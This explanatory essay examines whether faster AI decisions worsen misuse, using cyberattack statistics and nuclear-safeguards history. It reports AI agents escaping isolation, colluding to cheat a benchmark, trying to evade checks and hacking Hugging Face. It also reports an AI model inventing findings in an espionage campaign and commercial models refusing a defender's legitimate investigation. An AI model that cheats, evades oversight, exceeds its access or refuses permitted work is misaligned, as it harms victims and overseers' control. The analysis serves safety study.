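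An attacker who learns from each failure does better still. One fast copy of a model can use each result in its next attempt, while a thousand copies that all try at the same moment cannot learn from one another until the results come in. Serial speed, the speed of a single copy, therefore matters more for learning than the total decision rate does, and it has stayed near 50 tokens per second for most users.

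Learning also needs feedback. A program that attacks a website gets an answer in milliseconds, but one that sends phishing emails must wait for people to read them, and someone trying to culture a pathogen must wait for it to grow. Defenders can cut off feedback. If a website locks an account after three wrong passwords, the attacker gets only three guesses at that account, however fast the software is. The attacker may still move on to other accounts.

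### Fewer accomplices who might refuse or inform

A large fraud used to need many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or go to the police. Suppose each accomplice independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting the fraud. The chance that nobody does either is 36% with 20 accomplices and 90% with two. The speed of an AI's decisions affects how many of these people one operator can replace.

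Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this to governments. Even dictators need supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow them. A dictator whose army and police were obedient machines would no longer face that risk.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental evidence on obedience at a much smaller scale. Participants instructed machines to do tasks in which the participants had an incentive to cheat. They asked for more cheating when they could do so without giving the machine precise instructions, for instance by setting a general goal. According to the summary in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), the machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates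 did. Cheating on an experimental task is far less serious than shooting protesters, so the study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how it would work in a police force.

An attacker who replaces people with a commercial AI service also gains a new potential informer in the provider, which receives every request and can refuse it, report it or close the account. Closing an account stops all its decisions at once, however many it was making per second. A government can therefore reach a very large number of decisions by regulating a few providers, without examining each decision.

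This objection is strong while most misuse depends on a few providers, but two things weaken it. The provider may not recognise misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a phisher. An attacker can split the work into harmless-looking requests, and only the attacker's own program shows how they fit together.

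Attackers can also avoid the provider. Bernardi and colleagues expect access to become harder to control as the number of developers grows. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private or rented hardware, where no AI company reads the requests or can close the user's account. An attacker who switches to such a model may lose some quality and speed, but Kapoor and Narayanan say these models are only months behind the best closed ones.

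### What the argument's proponents mean by speed

The best-known arguments from speed concern people losing control of AI, and they cover far more than decision rates. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 page by Katja Grace and two colleagues for the research group AI Impacts, sets out the general form. "X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The page argues that advanced AI may bring very rapid change, while people need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. If events move fast enough, people will have almost no part in them, and a future that people do not help choose is likely to be bad for them. Like Wiener, the page compares this to a driver who has no time to react.

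AI Impacts lists four versions of the argument. AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than earlier technologies did, AI may produce other technologies such as weapons faster, or society may change faster. Only the first concerns decisions per second. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* gives an example of the third, warning that AI could help create new weapons of mass destruction faster than people can build safeguards. That could happen even if each AI system were slow.

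AI Impacts lists the counterargument that AI may also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, which would undermine premise 4. It also lists the objection that anyone who predicts an event as rare as the destruction of humanity should have to meet a high standard of proof. That objection has little force against the narrower argument about misuse, because fraud and hacking are common, and a fraudster only needs to act faster than one bank's fraud team.

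Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses a slow-motion video to make the argument about acting faster. Transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, so people might seem as motionless as plants or rocks to a digital mind running at that speed. The video is slowed down by a factor of only about 100. Critch has presented the comparison to around 30 people, with and without the video, and found that those who watched it spent more time thinking of ways things could go wrong.

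The video is a good illustration, but its factor of 10 million has the same flaw as the clock-speed comparison that Erdil criticised. A factor of 100 would still be enough for many kinds of misuse, because a two-hour response would give the machine the equivalent of more than eight days to work. The comparison is weakest for physical action, since moving a drone 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy.

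In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses a smaller ratio. He imagines a country of perhaps 50 million AI geniuses that takes ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, and says the best possible counterargument is that they lack physical bodies.

Forethought is concerned with institutions that have too little time. It imagines the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

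Faster AI decisions would make misuse harder to govern because people would still need time to think and parliaments would still meet on the same schedule. If everything sped up equally, events would simply happen sooner. Forethought compares this uneven acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, and expects it to make the pacing problem ten times worse.

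Forethought's case depends mainly on AI doing research, but it also bears on premise 1. Forethought estimated that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year. Growth in computing power for running them accounted for a factor of 2.5, and more efficient models for a factor of 10. Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold growth is for a fixed model, so it leaves out gains in model efficiency. If Forethought is right about efficiency, the number of decisions of a given quality is growing much faster than you would expect from the number of chips.

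### Can people keep control anyway?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity, which people can keep under control. They grant that people are slow, but say this does not matter in most areas, because the work does not require long calculations at high speed or very fast reactions. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

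They reject the idea that a person should approve every AI decision, because the reviewer would either approve decisions without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, circuit breakers, limits on what a system can access, and reversible actions. These are sensible ways for a company to control its own AI, but a criminal will not adopt them. Wiener's advice leaves the same gap.

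Their answer to misuse is to strengthen the systems that attackers target. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people from phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. A filter checks each message as it arrives, so with enough computing power it can handle a thousand times as many messages without slowing down. Where these defences work, premise 4 is false.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations have to change how they work. In a later essay, they explicitly separate this forecast from their argument about misuse, since an attacker can skip organisational adoption. People still sometimes attribute to them the view that dangerous uses will spread slowly. The AI Futures Project thinks even legitimate users often skip organisational adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical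 decisions. It expects the most aggressive adopters to determine how fast AI spreads.

The history of computer security partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. After worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies improved their software, tested it automatically and paid people to report flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids still have weak defences. Bengio and colleagues found that efforts to make society resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested. The AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary defences would work against AI far more capable than today's, though its concern is more about what such AI could do than how fast it could act.

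Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about harms that software can recognise one at a time, such as a known virus, and less convincing about harms that appear only when someone combines many innocent-looking actions. Their example of the phishing email suggests that a filter may have some of the same trouble recognising the harm as the model that wrote the email. Their 2025 analysis also leaves out military AI, so it does not settle whether control remains possible in war.

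### What evidence would decide the argument?

Assessing Premise 1 requires counts of what AI systems do. Estimates of chips and tokens already give a rough answer, and providers could improve on it by publishing how many actions their agents take.

Premise 2 is the hardest to check. Providers would have to report both how many requests they classify as misuse and how many they handle in total, since more cases may only reflect more users. Even then, the figures would leave out open-weight models and undetected misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database draws its cases from news reports. The argument from volume would fail if the share of harmful decisions fell as fast as the total rose.

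For premise 3, researchers could compare losses per attempted attack from year to year and record how much victims later recover. Better filters should lower the average loss per attempt, while better-written messages should raise it.

Testing premise 4 requires response times for the same kind of attack over several years, measured from the first harmful act, not the first alert. The faster response to cyberattacks that Taddeo and Floridi reported in 2018 counts against the premise, but it covers no other kind of misuse. If harmful decisions grew 3.4-fold a year and nothing else changed, response times would have to fall by about 71% a year to keep damage constant. A two-hour response would have to shrink to 35 minutes after one year, ten minutes after two and three minutes after three.

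## What has AI misuse at machine speed looked like so far?

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying operation in which its AI model, Claude, did most of the hacking. The case provides real figures for how fast AI agents can attack and how few people they need. Later cases and industry statistics show how long defenders take to respond.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

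People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as which data to steal. Anthropic's shorter announcement puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If each review takes ten minutes and comes once every four hours, one person could keep 24 such operations going at once.

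At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's announcement originally gave the rate as thousands per second, which was hundreds of times too high, and the company corrected it the next day. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests would take a little under half an hour.

Human hackers could not match that rate, as Anthropic says, but ordinary scanning software has sent requests much faster for decades. Such software works through a fixed list, whereas Claude could choose its next step based on what the last one had revealed.

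Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators had told Claude that they were doing defensive security testing, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for a long time. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. The report does not give the campaign's start date, so it gives no response time.

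Some outsiders doubted the account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why attackers should get so much more cooperation from AI models than everyone else does. Other researchers compared the AI to hacking tools that had existed for years. Anthropic's report names no victims and omits technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have checked. Anthropic also sells AI to defenders and advises them in the report to use it. The report's accounts of invented results and a low success rate are probably its most reliable details, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to make them up.

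### How fast do intruders move, and how fast do defenders patch?

One campaign cannot show whether attacks in general are getting faster. The best statistics come from companies that investigate break-ins for their clients. These companies also sell protection, so they benefit from alarming numbers, and their clients may not be typical.

The 27-second intrusion mentioned earlier was the fastest "breakout" the security company CrowdStrike (2026) saw in 2025. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to another system on it. The average for criminal intruders was 29 minutes. CrowdStrike describes this as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

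Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, measures other parts of an intrusion. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and CPO Magazine reported the study's figures on patching, the repair of known software flaws.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Source |
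|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a criminal to reach a second system | about 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) | CrowdStrike |
| Median time until one criminal group hands access to another | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) | Kutscher |
| Median time an intruder stays undetected | 11 days | 14 days | Kutscher |
| Median time to patch a flaw | 32 days | 43 days | CPO Magazine |

Attackers have become faster while defenders have taken longer to detect them. The median intruder in Mandiant's cases went undetected for 14 days. That is nearly 700 times the average breakout time in CrowdStrike's cases, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. In espionage cases, the median time undetected was 122 days.

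AI does not explain all of this. Kutscher attributes the drop from eight hours to 22 seconds to a change in how criminals divide their work. Groups that specialise in breaking into networks increasingly install their partners' software during the first break-in, so the partners no longer have to buy access and set up their tools. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this pattern appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and blames most successful intrusions on human and organisational failures.

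The figures for new software flaws are even less favourable to defenders. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the software's maker released a patch. Customers cannot stop such early attacks by installing patches faster. The mean may hide a lot of variation, since a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could skew it.

Defenders can fix a flaw once a patch exists, but many are slow to do so. According to CPO Magazine, organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. They also had 50% more critical flaws to fix.

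Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws sooner, cutting the time for defence "from months to mere hours". In Verizon's data, exploited flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Mandiant found almost the same share, 32%, but in its investigations exploits had already been the most common way in for six years. The change may therefore reflect whose breaches each company studies as much as it reflects AI.

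Both reports cover 2025, before the strongest current models were released. In August 2026, CrowdStrike reported that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing code that showed the flaws were exploitable.

Attackers would now gain little from exploiting known flaws even faster. Suppose a patch and the demonstration code come out on the same day, attackers start using the flaw one day later, and an organisation installs the patch 43 days after its release, leaving it exposed for 42 days. If AI cut the attackers' preparation from one day to one hour, the exposure would grow by about 2%, whereas patching in half the time would cut it by about half.

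### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody told the agents to do this or wanted them to, so it was not misuse. The incident is still evidence of how fast agents can act and how long people take to notice, which would matter just as much if a criminal used similar agents to break in.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the safeguards in its commercial products to see what the models could do without them. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could have done with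 OpenAI's products.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' actions from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

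About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning indicates that they were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required answers. They did not simply submit these, because they expected an automatic check to reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around such a check, but OpenAI was not using one.

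OpenAI's detection of the attack was outside the scope of METR's work. The dates below also come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to agents exchanging messages during an earlier run of the test. They let the run continue. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and shuts it down. |
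| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in. |

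Hugging Face took about two and a half days to stop the agents, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had not known about the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI made the discovery after agents' activity inside its own network triggered an alert.

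The agents acted quickly, but at a pace of seconds rather than milliseconds. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. For the busiest day, 11 July, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds. These figures leave out much of what the agents did on OpenAI's side. A small team working in shifts could type commands at the recorded rate, but would have struggled to analyse the results as quickly.

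People also had time to intervene. After the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, they took almost 13 hours to gain extensive control over several groups of machines. A response within an hour could have prevented most of that, but the intrusion happened on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

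Luck may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main attack coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why, but thinks an unrelated process probably ended their runs. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The main failure at OpenAI was one of judgement. On 27 June, its staff had both things Wiener thought necessary to avert a disaster. They could have stopped the test, and they knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had planned, but they decided that stopping was unnecessary. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and it has since built a system for halting such runs.

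AI also made the defence faster. Hugging Face first learned of the break-in from software that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI services had slowed the company down by refusing the job, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's copies of the attack commands from an attacker's requests. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

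### When speed is not the limit

In the cases so far, a faster attacker might do more harm before a defender reacted. In other cases, the attacker's slowest step depends little on how fast a computer decides.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues tested what would happen if someone used software designed to find new medicines to look for poisons instead. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, nearly two per second. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, although the researchers had not given the software those molecules as examples.

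The researchers made none of the molecules. As with the biological weapons discussed earlier, someone who wanted to use one would still face slow physical steps, which faster software would not shorten. The experiment raises more concern about what people can learn from AI than about how fast they can act on it.

Some attacks carried out entirely on computers also depend little on speed. Kutscher describes espionage groups that try to stay hidden as long as possible rather than act fast. Some intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep activity records for only 90 days, so they can no longer find out how such intruders got in. Faster chips would do little for a spy who wants to read a network's traffic for a year, and a burst of activity might expose the spy, as sustained activity did in Anthropic's case.

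The speed of an attack can also depend on how quickly the victim responds. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone in conversation, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. A faster computer cannot make an employee talk or decide sooner, although AI might let one criminal hold many conversations at once.

### Which effects of speed do these cases support?

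Of the four ways speed might help an attacker, the best supported is doing more damage before anyone responds. Defenders take days or weeks to do things that attackers do in minutes or hours. In most of these cases, however, the defenders' delay affects the outcome much more than the attackers' decision rate does, so AI could double that rate without making much difference.

At least one campaign of AI misuse has run at machine speed. CrowdStrike describes a case of "LLMjacking", in which criminals use other people's AI accounts at the owners' expense. The campaign made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or almost 1,700 per second. Each request adds to the bill, so the damage grows directly with speed, and someone alerted after two minutes would already be too late. A spending limit set in advance could cap the loss without anyone having to react.

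The cases also support the idea that attackers need fewer people. In Anthropic's case, a few human decisions directed hours of AI work. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, an entry on a little-known wiki, describes a similar reduction in labour outside a state spy agency. According to its summary of findings by the security company Gambit Security, one operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. Neither case shows that the attackers had been held back by accomplices who might refuse or inform on them. A state-backed group can probably find enough willing hackers. AI reduced the skilled labour it needed, but the AI company informed on it, as a human accomplice might have.

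The best evidence on learning from failure comes from the Hugging Face attack, which nobody intended. The agents shared what they found, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This qualifies the earlier point that serial speed matters more for learning than the number of copies, because many copies can also learn quickly if they exchange results while they work. Anthropic's case shows that learning can also go wrong, since an agent that invents a success may base its next attempt on it.

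The weakest evidence is for the claim that speed leads to more harmful acts. *2026 DBIR AI as catalyst* (2026), a blog post about Verizon's study, cites a Verizon and Anthropic analysis of 793 people or groups who misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic took action against all of them, about two a day. The figure counts offenders rather than their actions, and only those one company caught, so it cannot show whether misuse is growing with the number of AI decisions.

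## How did nuclear controls give governments time to respond?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around an estimate of how quickly a government could turn a given material into a bomb. It tries to check the material often enough to notice a loss before a bomb could be ready. Governments took about 30 years to reach this approach. They first tried secrecy and then considered putting the whole technology under international ownership.

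Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons usually use about 90%. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant can extract it chemically. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can therefore serve power stations or weapons.

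### Secrecy

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, a bomb might be possible. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their measurements. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and Szilárd and Enrico Fermi then released their own results.

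A second attempt in 1940 went better. A committee of American physicists began reviewing papers on fission, and journals held back the ones the committee considered dangerous. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds them divided over what secrecy achieved. Katja Grace concluded in 2015 that Szilárd's success was limited or ambiguous at best, though his efforts probably contributed to the later censorship. The philosopher Toby Ord was more sceptical in 2022, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He thinks key AI ideas would leak just as quickly, so developers should not postpone safety research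 in the hope that secrecy will keep rivals far behind.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. It is hard to tell how much of that delay came from secrecy. Spies had given Soviet scientists a detailed description of an American bomb, but they still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Producing the materials probably delayed them longer than designing the bomb did.

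Congress turned wartime secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The federal government took ownership of all fissionable material and the plants that produced it, and put a civilian commission in charge. Information about making nuclear weapons was secret as soon as it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out without seeing a government file. The act also stopped the government from sharing such information with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

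### The plan for an international monopoly

While Congress was debating the act, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal were working on an international plan. Their March 1946 report rejected relying on inspections alone. If every country could legally run enrichment plants, inspectors would have to catch small thefts and guess at the owners' intentions.

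The report proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving safer activities such as medical research to individual countries. A government that opened its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules whatever its reasons, so the plant itself would be a warning sign. The advisers wanted such signs to appear early enough for other countries to act, a principle the IAEA later expressed in days and months.

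Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the plan failed.

Two of the works Hatz reviews explain the failure somewhat differently. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet view that the plan would cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when powerful people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

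### Technology in return for inspections

In December 1953, President Eisenhower offered a different bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries with nuclear technology would help others use it for civilian purposes, under international supervision. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and prevent military ones.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the bargain much broader. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament. All other members gave up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections, called safeguards, of their nuclear material in return for access to civilian technology. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from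 getting the bomb.

The IAEA does not inspect all countries equally. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it checks only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers, and only the items covered by its agreements in India, Israel and Pakistan. The IAEA also cannot impose penalties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency's 35-member board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto either measure.

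In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries began meeting in London the next year, and in 1978 the IAEA published their guidelines. Buyers had to accept safeguards on listed equipment, and suppliers agreed to be cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. These guidelines gave governments time that inspections could not, because a country that could not buy an enrichment plant would need years to develop one.

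### Timing inspections against the bomb

Inspectors need to know what amount of missing material matters and how soon it could become a weapon. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

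Conversion time is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. When the IAEA estimates it, it assumes that a country has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and made all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time to move the material to the plant and to assemble the bomb.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* also gives timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect the sudden removal of one significant quantity. The IAEA kept the same quantities and conversion times in the 2022 edition.

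| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused compounds or mixtures | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

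The times differ because some materials need more work. Irradiated fuel is dangerously radioactive, and someone has to extract the plutonium or uranium before shaping it. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment, and a bomb requires a lot of it. About 1.7 tonnes of uranium in reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

Suppose a country has enough highly enriched uranium oxide for one bomb and would need 21 days to convert it into metal parts. Inspectors visit every 90 days. If the country removes the oxide just after a visit, it has the parts on day 21, and the inspectors discover the loss on day 90, too late to give any warning.

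More generally, if $C$ is the conversion time, $I$ the interval between visits and $a$ the time needed to analyse the results, the warning that inspectors can guarantee is:

$$W = C - (I + a)$$

With visits every 14 days and two days of analysis, inspectors would detect the loss at least five days before the parts were ready. If the interval between visits is longer than the conversion time, $W$ is negative, and a country that starts just after a visit can always finish the parts before inspectors detect the loss.

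Inspectors can make that choice harder by varying the dates. If visits come at random moments averaging one every 90 days, the chance that at least one falls within a given 21-day period is $1-e^{-21/90}$, or about 21%. That is a poor chance of detecting bomb-making, but a fixed 90-day schedule gives no chance if the country knows the dates. The IAEA now uses short-notice random inspections in some countries, and some countries let it receive data remotely from its equipment between visits.

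By this formula, the IAEA's one-month detection goal does not guarantee any warning for the most dangerous materials, because metal parts could be ready about three weeks before a monthly inspection found anything missing. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goals match only the longest conversion times. The goals are looser than they sound in the 2001 glossary, where the IAEA wrote that detection times should correspond approximately to conversion times.

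The gap is less alarming than it looks from the numbers alone, because a country would probably need longer to make its first bomb than the IAEA assumes. Seals and cameras can also reveal tampering with the material. Fear of being caught early may deter a government from trying, though the IAEA acknowledges that this effect is essentially impossible to measure.

A country could also steal plutonium slowly. Taking 22 grams a day would yield 8 kilograms in a year, and each day's loss might look like a measurement error. Inspectors therefore compare the amount that entered a plant with the amount that left and the amount that remains. They have to balance missed thefts against false alarms. In 2001, the IAEA usually set the chance of a false alarm in its statistical tests at 5% or less. It used a detection probability of 90% where it wanted high assurance and 20% where it accepted low assurance.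 The attackers who give an AI model many harmless-looking tasks also rely on each step looking innocent, but inspectors have no comparable inventory to show whether the tasks add up to a crime.

The IAEA's practice has become less uniform since 2001. It has long allowed itself more time in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. It now writes a separate plan for each country, based on the steps that country could plausibly take to get material for a bomb. But it still applied the one-month goal to Iran's highly enriched uranium in July 2025.

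### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with a method from the Manhattan Project. Some of the work had taken place in buildings that were not on the IAEA inspectors' list at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. More frequent visits to the declared material would not have revealed those buildings.

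In 1992, supplier countries added dual-use industrial equipment to their export guidelines. The next year, the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. It led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country reports more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining, and gives inspectors access to more places. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes after 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards. But a country with something to hide can refuse to sign the Additional Protocol or stop applying it.

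In North Korea, inspectors found a problem early enough for governments to respond. In 1992, their measurements suggested that the country had extracted plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. A 1994 deal froze its reactors but collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

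Governments therefore had 14 years to respond after the first warning and 45 months after the withdrawal, but they lacked a response they could agree on and that North Korea would accept. Wiener wrote that averting a disaster takes both information and a way to act on it.

### Iran

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. *Iran and the IAEA*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, says the IAEA's first special report, in June 2003, gave a glimpse of 18 years of covert activity. By the IAEA's measure, detection had taken far too long, but Iran had not built a bomb, so governments still had time to act.

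Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 until February 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and several rounds of sanctions followed. In 2015, Iran agreed with six other countries to accept close inspections and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. American officials said the limits would increase the time Iran needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. In the formula's terms, negotiators were lengthening the path to a bomb and shortening the interval between inspections.

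The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran gradually exceeded the limits, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and became the only treaty member without nuclear weapons to produce uranium enriched to 60%.

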